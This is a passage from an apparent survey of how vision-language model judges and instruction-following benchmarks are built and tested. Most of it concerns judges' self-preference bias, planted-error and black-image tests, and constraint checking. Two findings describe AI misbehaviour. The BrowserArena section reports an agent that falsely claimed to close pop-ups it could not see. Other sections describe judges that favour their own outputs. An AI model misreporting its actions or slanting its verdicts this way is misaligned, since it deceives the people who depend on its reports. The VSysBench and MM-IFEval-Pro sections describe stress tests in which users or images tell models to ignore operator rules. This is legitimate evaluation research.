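The table therefore doesn't establish self-preference, though it is compatible with some. A better test would have GPT-4 judge the same comparisons between model answers and the reference that people voted on, and look at those where all five voters chose the model's answer. Careless voting can't explain many unanimous results, so if GPT-4 still often picked the reference, it would have to be either biased or misled by the caption. Repeating the test with a text-only judge from another developer would help separate these causes, because both judges would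 have the same caption.

### Evidence from 2026

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to earlier tests and finds that judges that can see the image also favor particular models.

One solution is to compare answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 text questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, marked each one out of 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average marks differed by at most 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers got 9.25 and 9.375.

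Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included one of its own answers. The researchers measured how often it chose that answer and subtracted a baseline, measured on comparisons without its own answers, to allow for general preferences about style and position. If a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time and the baseline is 50%, its self-preference is 12 points. Because a model that chose at random would show no self-preference, each judge first had to pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs that differed by 2.5 marks or more.

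More capable models were often no fairer as judges, and some were more biased. This is awkward for benchmark designers, who usually choose the strongest available model as the judge. Yang, Hu and colleagues use the term "Machiavellian" for judges that can recognize quality but still favour their own outputs.

The method depends on how well GPT-5 and Gemini identify answers of equal quality. Their marks for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time, so some pairs labelled equal probably weren't. On deliberately difficult cases, the labels matched those of three human experts 79.8% of the time. Random mislabelling should mostly cancel out over many pairs. A greater risk is that GPT-5 and Gemini score certain models' answers too low, because a model that scored its own answers accurately would then appear to favour itself.

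Judges may also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this using judges that never mark their own answers, and cites earlier studies that found it, along with a preference for models that behave like the judge. Some of the work it reviews links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If that is right, a judge could favour its own writing without recognizing it, because the phrasing is familiar. A model trained on GPT-4's answers would then benefit when GPT-4 is the judge, as Bitton and colleagues feared.

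### Reducing self-preference

Hiding who wrote each answer helps. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction. VisIT-Bench and TouchStone avoid this by calling the answers "Response A" and "Response B" or "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", though a judge may still recognize the style.

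Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would bring a bias of 12 points down to about 8. The change requires only a new prompt.

The best precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the references. If GPT-4 both writes the references and judges the answers, self-preference lowers every other model's win rate against the reference. It has less effect on comparisons between two other models, unless one of them was trained on GPT-4's outputs. VisIT-Bench's Elo ratings come mostly from such comparisons, so the bias affects them less than it affects the win rates.

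Changing the judge may only replace one set of preferences with another, so it is worth running two judges from different developers on a sample and having people settle the disagreements. In a sample of 200 comparisons between a model's answers and GPT-4's references, GPT-4 and the other judge might disagree on 40. People then review only those 40, without knowing which judge chose which answer. Suppose GPT-4 picked the reference in 35 of them, and people side with the other judge in 28 of those 35. GPT-4 has then been favouring its own answers, and the designer should recompute the win rates with the other judge.

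## Judging with a model that sees the image

An image-seeing judge is a vision-language model that receives the picture along with the answers it grades. It can check details that no caption mentions, such as whether the jeep in a song title is really red or whether the burnt pizza has mushrooms on it. It can also examine a paper-folding diagram directly. The benchmark designer no longer has to pay someone to describe the picture for every new request.

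In exchange, the designer loses control over the facts the judge uses. When the judge works from a caption, a person can correct the caption before judging starts, and every verdict rests on the same written facts. A judge that sees the image interprets it anew each time, so it may count two ramps at the shop in one comparison and one in the next. If it misreads a blurred label the same way a tested model does, it gives that model credit for a mistake.

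The judge may also barely use the image and favour whichever answer sounds more plausible. This is harder to notice because its verdicts will look much like those of a judge that does use the image.

### The first image-seeing judges

Researchers tested such judges within months of OpenAI opening image input to developers. In January 2024, Lee, Kim and colleagues presented *Prometheus-Vision*, an open model trained only to judge. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 150,000 answers, each with a mark from 1 to 5 and written feedback. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, produced the answers, marks and feedback. For each answer, the judge receives the image, the request, a reference answer and a scoring guide written for that request.

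On 15 items from VisIT-Bench, the trained judge's marks followed human raters' marks less closely than GPT-4V's did. Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute this to charts and other text-heavy images, which were rare in the training data. The marks from text-only GPT-4, which read captions by LLaVA-1.5, followed the human marks slightly more closely than GPT-4V's did, but 15 items are far too few to show that captions work better. A larger test on 500 VisIT-Bench items had no human marks and measured only how closely each judge's marks followed GPT-4V's.

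A month later, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4V with human annotators on answers to requests from 14 datasets, including VisIT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4V picked the same winner as the annotators in 77.3% of pairwise comparisons. Its scores for single answers were much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.490 with the human scores. Adding three reasoning steps before the verdict reduced invented details but also lowered agreement with the annotators.

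In a side experiment on a sample of 425 comparisons, Chen, Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a written description, then removed the description too. Again excluding ties, GPT-4V agreed with people in 87.8% of cases with the description and 86.8% with neither. The better answer is often also clearer and more complete, so a judge can pick it without checking any visual details. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the image.

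### Planted errors

A more demanding test uses pairs of answers that differ only in one planted error. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) introduced one such set, FOCUS. Of its 4,089 items, 2,363 concern generated images and 1,726 concern written answers about images. The written answers respond to 600 requests from seven benchmarks, including VisIT-Bench and TouchStone.

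Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each request, and people reviewed the answers. Gemini then produced altered versions, which human annotators checked and sorted. In 1,253 of them, the change is an error that should lower the score. For example, a chef's knife becomes a cleaver, a red car turns blue, or a book moves from under the table to on top of it. The other 473 have only harmless changes, such as a paraphrase.

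Four models judged the answers in three formats, and a missed error means something different in each:

- **One answer at a time.** The judge marks the sound answer and the altered one separately. It misses the error if the mark stays the same.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees both answers, once in each order. It misses the error if it fails to choose the sound answer alone.
- **With a reference.** The judge marks the altered answer with the sound one as its reference. It misses the error if it gives full marks.

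For the first two formats, Khan and colleagues tried four prompts. One was plain, one added grading rules, one asked for separate verdicts on qualities such as completeness and visual grounding, and one did both. The ranges in the table run from the best prompt to the worst.

| Judge | One answer at a time | Pairwise comparison | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8–36.6% missed | 11.6–13.3% | 15.1% |
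| GPT-5.4 | 26.4–44.8% | 15.3–17.2% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6–47.6% | 14.5–22.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.3–40.8% | 13.6–14.7% | 21.8% |

Even the best combination of judge and prompt missed about 145 of the 1,253 errors, and the worst missed nearly 600. Gemini's lead in pairwise comparison may be partly due to familiarity, since Gemini wrote the sound answers.

Judging one answer at a time is probably even less reliable than the first column suggests, because any change in the mark counts as noticing the error, even a rise, and the marks also changed for harmless edits. With separate verdicts and grading rules, GPT-5.4's marks stayed the same for 26.4% of the real errors and 25.8% of the harmless edits, so they changed about as often for a paraphrase as for a mistake. Separate verdicts lowered the miss rates of all four judges in this format, but part of that gain may arise only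 because several marks have more chances to change than one.

In pairwise comparison, a judge choosing at random would pick the sound answer far less than 80% of the time, so luck can't explain the results. The format's weakness is that the judges rarely declared a tie, even when the two versions were equally good. They recognized this in only 12.0 to 22.5% of such cases.

This matters most for models of similar quality. Suppose two models answer 100 requests. Their answers are equally good on 40, and each model wins 30 of the other 60. The judge calls 7 of the 40 equal pairs ties and picks a winner in the other 33. If it favors model A's phrasing and gives A 25 of those 33, A wins overall by 55 to 38, although neither model is better.

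This test made judging with a reference unusually easy. The altered answer matched the reference word for word except at the error, so the judge only had to spot the difference, yet it still missed 15 to 22% of the errors. When Khan and colleagues reworded the reference, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. A real answer shares much less wording with the reference, so miss rates in a real benchmark may well be higher.

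FOCUS also tests more than vision. At least 59 of the planted errors are contradictions within the answer, such as a bridge that is both open and closed, and 58 more reverse a cause and its effect, as in wet ground causing rain. A judge could catch many of these without the picture. Another 131 items only drop or blur a detail, such as calling a Tesla a vehicle, and whether that deserves a lower mark depends on what the user asked.

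More reasoning did not reliably help. With more reasoning, judges missed fewer errors when scoring one answer at a time, but in pairwise comparison a low or medium reasoning setting generally did better than a high one. Some judges described the error in their explanation but did not lower the score. Counting those explanations as detections improved the results only slightly.

### Does the judge use the image?

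*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), also from April, measures more directly whether a judge relies on the image. It has 1,804 samples based on material from 29 benchmarks. The requests are new and designed so that an answer can't be checked without the image. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the judge's input is changed. In five of the nine tests, the change removes or swaps something the judge needs, and in the other four it is harmless, such as adding a redundant caption to the request.

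For the five damaging changes, the mark should fall. Lee, Park and Im measure the fall with what they call Bias-Deviation:

$$\text{BD} = \text{average of } \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\ 0)}{y - 1}$$

Here *y* is the first mark and *ŷ* is the mark after the change. The denominator is the largest possible fall, since 1 is the lowest mark. An answer that falls from 9 to 7 loses 2 of a possible 8 points, so its value is 0.25. A fall from 9 to 1 gives a value of 1, and a mark that stays the same or rises gives 0. The average leaves out answers that started at 1, because they can't fall.

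| Judge | Black image | Image from another item | Request from another item | No image and no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.917 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.890 | 0.362 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.547 |

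If a black rectangle replaced the picture, an answer originally scored 9 would fall on average to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 3.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.5 with GPT-5.1. Part of GPT-5.1's small drop may be ordinary fluctuation, since harmless changes to the picture also moved its scores for such an answer by roughly one point up or down.

The third column of results helps to explain the others. Nearly every judge detected when an answer belonged to a different request, which is possible from the text alone, but far fewer detected when it belonged to a different picture. Many of the 26 judges were apparently checking the answer against the request without checking its claims against the picture. Prometheus-Vision did this too, even though it was trained to judge image-based answers.

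A careful judge shown a black image could sensibly refuse to give a mark instead of giving a low one, so Lee, Park and Im repeated the tests on three judges with the option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained in 17.2% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B, another trained judge, in 6.5%. The overall results for the remaining cases were slightly worse than before, so the lack of that option in the original tests doesn't explain the problem.

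Some judges did better when prompted to break the task into criteria and inspect the request, the image and the answer in turn before giving a mark. The average over all nine tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic. LLaVA-Critic did worse when simply told to verify all three inputs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models in this table, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges. FOCUS includes a later model from each company. In its pairwise comparisons, the share of errors that GPT-5.4 missed was only two to five percentage points higher than the share Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. This suggests that the large gap between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro may have narrowed, but FOCUS has no test without the image, so its results can't confirm this. Repeating the black-image test takes only a few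 hundred model calls, so a designer should run it on the judge that the benchmark will use.

### Is a judge better with the image than without it?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that judges agreed with people less when working from visual material than from text. Only one of these studies is about descriptions of photographs, so they give limited support for having judges work from captions.

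*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) uses short Chinese captions in which a single changed character introduces an error, such as the wrong colour for a tennis player's shirt. Twenty-five people scored the captions from 0 to 100. For half of the captions they saw the photograph, and for the other half they saw a correct caption written by a person. GPT-4o and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, did the task both ways. Two DeepSeek models, which can't see images, did only the text version.

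The table shows how closely each judge's marks matched those of people who saw the photograph. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the marks, while ordinary correlation also depends on the distances between them.

| Judge and what it received | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, photograph | 0.506 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o, correct caption | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Doubao, photograph | 0.544 | 0.680 |
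| Doubao, correct caption | 0.745 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek-V3, correct caption | 0.766 | 0.670 |

Judges given text ranked the errors more as people did, but judges given the photograph did just as well by ordinary correlation. GPT-4o also scored captions much too high when it worked from text. For captions with the wrong age, people who saw the photograph gave about 53 out of 100 on average, while GPT-4o gave about 46 with the photograph and 78 with the correct caption.

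This result carries over to image requests only where the caption is as good as the one in the experiment. The correct caption contained exactly the fact that the faulty one got wrong, so the judge only had to compare two nearly identical sentences. The correlations are also imprecise, because they come from eight photographs and 32 faulty captions in each condition. Sun and colleagues do show that a text-only judge can rank errors well when someone has already written down the relevant fact.

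In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), users watched two AI agents attempt the same task on websites and voted for the better one. GPT-4o also judged 25 of these contests. It agreed with the users 79% of the time when it had only the written log of each agent's steps, 68% when it also had the screen recordings, and 48% when it had only the recordings.

The drop from 79% to 68% is a difference of about three contests, so it could easily be luck. The users' votes were also not a very stable standard, because the majority vote of a new group of people matched them only 63.2% of the time. A screen recording is much harder to follow than one photograph, and the log already describes most of what happens in it, while few benchmark images come with such a complete written record.

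The agents wrote much of that log, which creates another problem for a text-only judge. Anupam and colleagues found that one agent, based on DeepSeek-R1, regularly and falsely reported closing pop-up banners that it could not see. A judge with only the log cannot detect these false reports, just as a judge with only a caption cannot check a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention.

The contrast between text and images is far larger in *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked office documents produced by agents. Its marks had a rank correlation of 0.790 with human marks on 24 pieces of work that it read as text, but −0.259 on 24 that it saw as screenshots, such as slides, spreadsheets and web pages. In the screenshot group, work that people marked higher tended to get lower marks from Claude.

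With so few cases, the true correlation for screenshots could be anywhere between about −0.6 and slightly above zero, and even the top of that range is poor. But the judge graded different work in the two conditions, and slides and spreadsheets may be harder to grade than plain text for reasons unrelated to vision. Image requests also don't usually test the quality of a slide's design. The finding therefore transfers poorly to questions about photographs, but it is more relevant to requests about charts, forms and screenshots, where the judge has to read small text in a busy layout.

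In the same study, GPT-5.4 also marked 1,428 cases from screenshots, and its marks had a rank correlation of 0.866 with Sonnet's. Two judges from different developers can evidently agree well while at least one of them disagrees with people. On any benchmark, a second judge is useful for finding doubtful verdicts, but agreement between the two doesn't show that a verdict is right.

The fourth comparison is from *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026). Models produced images, text, audio and video, and Gemini 3 Flash checked each result against a list of criteria. Human annotators judged the results without seeing the list. Gemini's verdicts matched theirs on 66.5% of 415 images and 70.9% of 519 texts. That gap could be due to chance, and agreement on video was higher than on either, at 74.4%, so the study gives little reason to think that looking at images made the judge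 worse.

Patel and colleagues looked at a sample of cases in which the judge accepted a result that people had rejected. In most of them, the request was to edit a picture or video, and the result differed too much from the original. The judge had received the original but did not penalize the difference. This is a concern for requests with several images, because a judge with this weakness would probably also struggle to check an answer to a spot-the-difference request.

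None of these studies tests answers that mention a visible detail missing from the text, which is where a judge that sees the image should help most. In the caption experiment, the written description always covered the error, and in the agent contests, the log covered most of the action. A fair comparison for an instruction-following benchmark would have the same judge assess answers with true and invented details that are not in the caption, using the caption alone, the image alone and both together.

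### Choosing and testing a judge

A designer can run that comparison on a small scale before choosing a judge. The tests below need about 400 answers or pairs of answers and a few days of human work.

Two or three vision-language models are enough candidates for the judge. Because of self-preference, at least one should come from a developer that neither wrote the references nor has a model in the benchmark. Rank on a general leaderboard is a poor guide to how well a model judges, as Khan and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. A program can check word limits and similar requirements, so the judge doesn't need to be good at counting.

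The designer plants one visible error in each of 100 accepted answers drawn from all the instruction families, as when testing the people who check references. Another 50 answers get only a harmless paraphrase. Each judge compares the original with the altered version in both orders and may declare a tie, then repeats the comparisons with a black image.

If a judge picks the correct answer in both orders for 86 of the 100 errors with the real image but only 35 with the black one, it is clearly using the picture. If it still picks correctly for 80 with the black image, the errors are too easy to guess from the wording, and the designer needs subtler ones. On the 50 paraphrases, the judge should mostly declare ties. If it picks a winner in 40 of them, the benchmark should not treat narrow wins under that judge as meaningful.

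Swapping the images tests whether the judge uses them. The judge scores 50 answers from 1 to 10 with the right image, then again with a black image, and then with an image from another item. Ideally, that last image comes from the same family, such as a different shopfront, because almost any judge that uses the image at all will detect a pizza in place of a shop. The judge should be allowed to answer that it can't tell.

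If three answers' scores change from 9, 8 and 6 to 3, 8 and 1, their Bias-Deviation values are 0.75, 0 and 1, which average 0.58. The answer that stayed at 8 is worth checking. It may be a poem that suits any picture, in which case the problem is the request, or the judge may have given credit for a description of something that wasn't there.

Planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones, so the judge also needs to be compared with people on real answers. Five people who can see the image vote for the better answer, or a tie, in each of 200 pairs from the models under test. The sample should include plenty of close pairs, multi-image requests and images with text. Each judge then compares the same pairs three times, once with the image, once with the caption and once with both.

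To compare two arrangements, the designer should look only at the pairs on which exactly one of them matches the human majority. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 164 pairs when given the image and 152 when given the caption, with 22 pairs matched only with the image and 10 only with the caption. If the two arrangements were equally good, the difference between those last two counts would usually be below about 11, so a difference of 12 is just enough to favour the image. If the counts were 17 and 10, the sample would be too small to decide.

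In this example, the judge with the image still disagrees with people on 36 pairs. Someone should look at each picture and decide whether the judge misread it, ignored it or preferred a different style, or whether the voters were wrong. Answer length is a likely cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V's marks rose by 0.6 points on a five-point scale when they lengthened answers without changing the meaning.

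If most of the misreadings involve small print, the designer can add a transcription of the text to the judge's prompt. If they involve folded paper or differences between two images, and neither adding captions nor switching judges helps, people should judge those families. The designer should keep the test set private and run it again whenever the developer updates the judge, because a new version with the same name may read images differently.

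## Checking explicit constraints

Following an instruction can mean answering the request well or obeying its stated conditions, such as length, format, order, or what to mention or leave out. A model can do either without the other. If a user asks for a country-song title of at most four words to go with a picture, "One-Way Ticket, No Way Back" may suit the wheel cover of the jeep shown but is one word too long. "Dirt Roads Forever" is short enough but has nothing to do with the picture.

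VisIT-Bench and LLaVA-Bench mostly measure how good an answer is. A judge that picks the better of two titles may well overlook that one is a word over the limit, and the win rate won't show it. Other benchmarks therefore check each condition separately, using programs where possible. A condition that a short program can check, such as a word limit, is called a verifiable constraint. The idea comes from IFEval, a 2023 text-only benchmark with 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint.

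### Splitting a request into checks

Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a lamp in the middle, a blue mug to the left of the lamp and two books to the right. The request is to describe the photo in exactly three sentences, name the object left of the lamp, and use no colour words. Three models reply:

- **Model A:** "A lamp stands on a desk. A mug sits to its left. Two books lie to its right."
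- **Model B:** "A lamp stands on a desk. A clock sits to its left. Two books lie to its right."
- **Model C:** "A desk holds a lamp, with a blue mug to its left and two books to its right."

| Check | Who decides | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | program | pass | pass | fail |
| No colour words | program, with a judge for doubtful words | pass | pass | fail |
| Names the mug | judge with the image or a recorded answer | pass | fail | pass |
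| The rest is accurate | judge with the image or a full caption | pass | pass | pass |

Even counting sentences requires some care. A program that splits the text at every full stop will count an extra sentence in "Dr. Lee's desk", and the designer has to decide whether to treat a heading as a sentence.

Colour words are harder to check. A program that searches for the letters "red" will also reject "covered", and matching whole words doesn't separate the colour orange from the fruit. The program can pass replies that contain no listed word and send the rest to a judge, but it will miss any colour that isn't on the list.

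A program cannot tell from the reply alone which object is left of the lamp. If someone has recorded "mug" as the answer, a program can search for that word, but it would reject "cup" and accept "a mug to the right of the lamp". A judge handles both cases better if it reads the picture correctly.

B passes three of the four checks and C passes two, so a score based on the share of checks passed ranks B higher. But B gave the wrong answer to the only question in the request, which was what stood beside the lamp, so C would be more useful to someone who wanted to know.

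### MIA-Bench and MM-IFEval

In *MIA-Bench*, Qian, Ye and colleagues brought this kind of checking to image requests in July 2024. They wrote 400 requests by hand and split each into weighted parts worth 10 points in total. GPT-4o marked every part, including the word counts. It also had the highest score of the 29 models tested, 88.58%. When Claude 3 Opus was the judge in a follow-up test, it also gave GPT-4o a higher score than itself.

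One request is to imagine being the dog in a photograph and list two objects it can see without moving its head, using bullet points and at most 20 words. Three models each scored 8 out of 10, for different reasons. GPT-4o included a car that the dog couldn't see, InternVL named three objects instead of two, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. The total doesn't distinguish GPT-4o's misjudgment of the scene from XComposer2's mistake, which was only in the layout.

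Qian and colleagues also compared six models' ranks on MIA-Bench with their average ranks on six other image benchmarks. InternVL fell from second to fifth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from joint last to third. The sample is small, but the result suggests that following constraints is partly a separate skill from understanding images.

In September 2024, *MMMT-IF* (2024) extended the approach to conversations with several turns and checked all the conditions by running code. The following April, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-IFEngine*, presented MM-IFEval, which has 400 questions, 32 kinds of constraint and an average of 5.1 constraints per question. They check each constraint in one of three ways:

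- **By program.** For "between 20 and 30 words", a language model extracts the two numbers from the request, and a program counts the words.
- **By a judge reading one answer.** A ban on mentioning any colour goes to a judge.
- **By a judge comparing two answers.** For a condition such as a sad tone, the model answers again without the condition, and the judge decides whether the original answer fits it better.

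The comparison avoids having to define "sad", but it disadvantages a model that tends to write sadly even when not asked to. Ding and colleagues report in the published version that, on a sample of 30 questions with 162 constraints, the verdicts matched people's 90.74% of the time, so people disagreed with about 15 verdicts.

MM-IFEval has two parts. The first has 300 open-ended questions with constraints on the wording and form of the answer. The second has 100 perception questions with known answers, such as which letters remain visible when the right half of a poster is covered. GPT-4o scored highest with 64.6 overall, with 71.5 on output constraints and 44.0 on perception. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model without extra training, scored 50.8 overall, with 53.4 and 43.0 on the two parts. Nearly all of the 14-point gap comes from the output constraints, since the models' perception scores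 differ by a single question.

### Constraints that depend on the image

A model can write exactly three paragraphs without looking at the picture. He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, demonstrate this with an MM-IFEval question that calls for a photographer's journal entry about a photograph. A model that received no image wrote a fluent entry about stillness in a busy city. In He and colleagues' view, it satisfied all the textual constraints. (As printed, the entry lacks the bulleted lists that the request called for, which a program could have detected.)

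Their own benchmark, VC-IFEval, appeared in January 2026 and has 300 items with ten kinds of image-dependent constraint. Five concern what is visible, namely positions, attributes, comparisons, counts and text. For example, the model may have to describe only the objects in the upper-right quadrant. The other five require inference or imagination, such as explaining how the atmosphere would change at night. These are harder to judge because many different answers can be good.

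GPT-4o judges the answers in two ways. Constraint-following accuracy (CFA) measures whether an answer written with the image satisfies its constraints. For the image influence score (IIS), the model answers the same request again without the image, and GPT-4o decides whether the answer written with the image satisfies the constraints better. The final score is the average of the two over all *N* items:

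$$S = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{CFA}_i + \text{IIS}_i\right)$$

If a model satisfies its constraints on 180 of the 300 items, and its answer with the image wins on 240, the score is (180 + 240)/600, or 70%. A model with those two counts swapped gets the same score, although it satisfies its constraints more often and gains less from the image. He and colleagues report only this average, which was 67.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 57.3 for the 7B version of the same model and 50.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B. They tested no proprietary models.

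The image influence score measures whether the image improved an answer, not whether the answer was right. If the image shows a room with six chairs, an answer that describes the room but counts five will probably beat one written without the image that describes an imaginary office, and so get full credit for image influence. The score also depends on how bad the answer without the image is, since a plausible guess is harder to beat than a reply that no picture is visible.

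He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 400 examples from their training data. People agreed with 90% of its findings that a constraint had been violated and with 92% of its comparisons. The 90% covers only violations that GPT-4o reported, so it doesn't show how many GPT-4o missed. Judges that mark one answer at a time can miss a large share of visual errors, and constraint-following accuracy relies on such judges.

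*VCIFBench* (2026) takes constraint following to video, where the evidence is spread over time.

### Standing rules from an operator

A company that builds a shopping assistant on a general model usually gives it rules in a system message, which the model receives before the user's request. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) use VSysBench, released in August 2026, to test whether models follow such rules. They combined each of 517 image questions with known answers, taken from the older benchmark MM-Vet v2, with up to five rules. A rule might require an answer in JSON, a structured data format, or a tag giving the position of each object. Each of the 2,258 combinations appears twice, once with a cooperative user and once with a user who tells the model to ignore the rule, for a total of 4,516 test cases.

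Yeo and Kim describe the combinations as human-verified, but a person reviewed only 589 borderline ones and rejected 287 of them. The 1,956 that no person reviewed make up 87% of the final set.

GPT-5-Mini gives each answer a compliance score *c* and a correctness score *p*, both from 0 to 1. An answer counts as compliant if *c* is at least 0.8. The joint satisfaction rate gives credit for correctness only to compliant answers:

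$$\text{JSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge 0.8]\;p_i$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a compliant answer and 0 otherwise. In one case, a model correctly identified an orange but gave only two of the four coordinates the rule required. In another, it formatted the position tag properly but called the orange a banana. Neither answer adds to the joint rate, although the first would pass a test of correctness alone and the second would pass a test of compliance alone.

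Five of the 16 models show the range of results, in percent:

| Model | Correct, no rule | Correct, with rule | Obeys rule | Joint rate | Obeys rule when the user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 79.4 | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 83.5 | 40.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.1 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 29.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 24.2 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.6 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 2.5 | 14.2 |

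Yeo and Kim conclude that rules impose a "constraint tax" on correctness, which dropped from 83.1 without a rule to 52.4 with one. The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the same Claude Opus answers, correctness came out at 70.8 and 75.9. Measured against 83.1, the drop would be 12 or 7 points instead of 31. The rescoring covered only answers written under a rule, so we can't tell whether these judges would also have scored the answers without a rule higher than 83.1.

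Dividing the joint rate by the share of answers that obeyed the rule gives Claude Opus an average correctness of about 54 when it obeyed, compared with about 46 when it disobeyed. If the effort of obeying caused most of the drop in correctness, the disobedient answers should have been the better ones. This is a reason to doubt that obeying accounts for the whole drop, but it isn't conclusive, because a difficult image could cause both kinds of failure.

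The compliance scores depended less on the judge, although the order of the top two models still changed. GPT-5-Mini scored GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet scored it below. With a cooperative user, rules about visual content, such as locating objects, were the hardest kind by joint rate for 14 of the 16 models. Yeo and Kim describe them as the hardest for every model, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on rules about background knowledge.

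The last column of the table measures which instruction a model prioritizes. Qwen3-VL-32B rarely kept to the rule once the user objected, and the larger models in its family kept to it less often than the smaller ones. This is a serious weakness in a product with firm rules, but the model usually did what the user wanted, so it can follow instructions. A benchmark should report cases where the user objects separately from those with a cooperative user.

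VSysBench also measures how much a model's correctness varies when the same question comes with different rules. It doubles the standard deviation of each question's scores and averages the results across questions, so 0 means no variation. Low variation is only good if accuracy is high. With a cooperative user, LLaVA-1.5-7B varied less than Claude Opus, at 19.2 against 27.6, mainly because LLaVA was nearly always wrong.

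### Leaving everything to programs

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) uses programs instead of judges to check every constraint. It has 1,279 test items, with 52 kinds of constraint and an average of 3.0 constraints per item. It covers only Chinese and English, although its title describes it as multilingual. The two languages need different programs because Chinese has no spaces between words, so the Chinese length check counts characters. The benchmark also tests whether models keep to the user's request when the image contains competing instructions.

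Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.7%, followed by MiniCPM-V-4.5 at 76.8% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 74.5%. MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B both scored just under 65%. All five are open models, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest proprietary ones.

A program always gives the same answer the same verdict. Anyone can rerun it years later at almost no cost, and it has no bias toward its own style. Judges are less stable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) found that on *COMPLEXIF*, a text-only benchmark, changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking nearly the same.

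A designer who relies only on programs to check replies will tend to pick constraints that are easy to check. MM-IFEval-Pro includes some constraints that people often want, such as valid JSON or exactly three sentences, but it also includes replies that must be palindromes and sentences that must start with one of a few given letters. A condition like "explain it so that a nervous beginner isn't put off" is more useful than either kind, but no simple program can check it.

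Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on format constraints checked by a program and on instructions, such as those about tone or audience, checked by a judge. The top-ranked model depended on the type of constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on the format constraints, meeting all of them in 48.4% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best on the judge-checked instructions.

Selecting items by program has a drawback too. Xiao and colleagues kept an item only if a vision-language model had produced an answer that passed all the item's checks. This removes items with contradictory conditions, but also items whose conditions were possible to meet but too hard for that model.

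The most serious problem is that a model can pass every format check while misdescribing the image, as model B did with the clock. An empty reply even satisfies every ban on particular words. Xiao and colleagues' training experiment shows how far the two abilities can come apart. They trained two models on 13,547 examples with program-checked constraints, then tested them on MM-IFEval as well:

| Model | MM-IFEval-Pro | MM-IFEval, output constraints | MM-IFEval, perception |
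|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.7 | 61.3 | 51 |
| After training | 89.3 | 65.0 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.6 | 51.6 | 34 |
| After training | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33 |

InternVL gained 23 points on MM-IFEval-Pro and lost one on perception. It had mostly learned to obey format rules, so the first score alone would overstate how much better it became at handling image requests. Its gain on MM-IFEval's output constraints was only about four points, so part of the 23-point gain probably reflects familiarity with the particular constraints in the training set.

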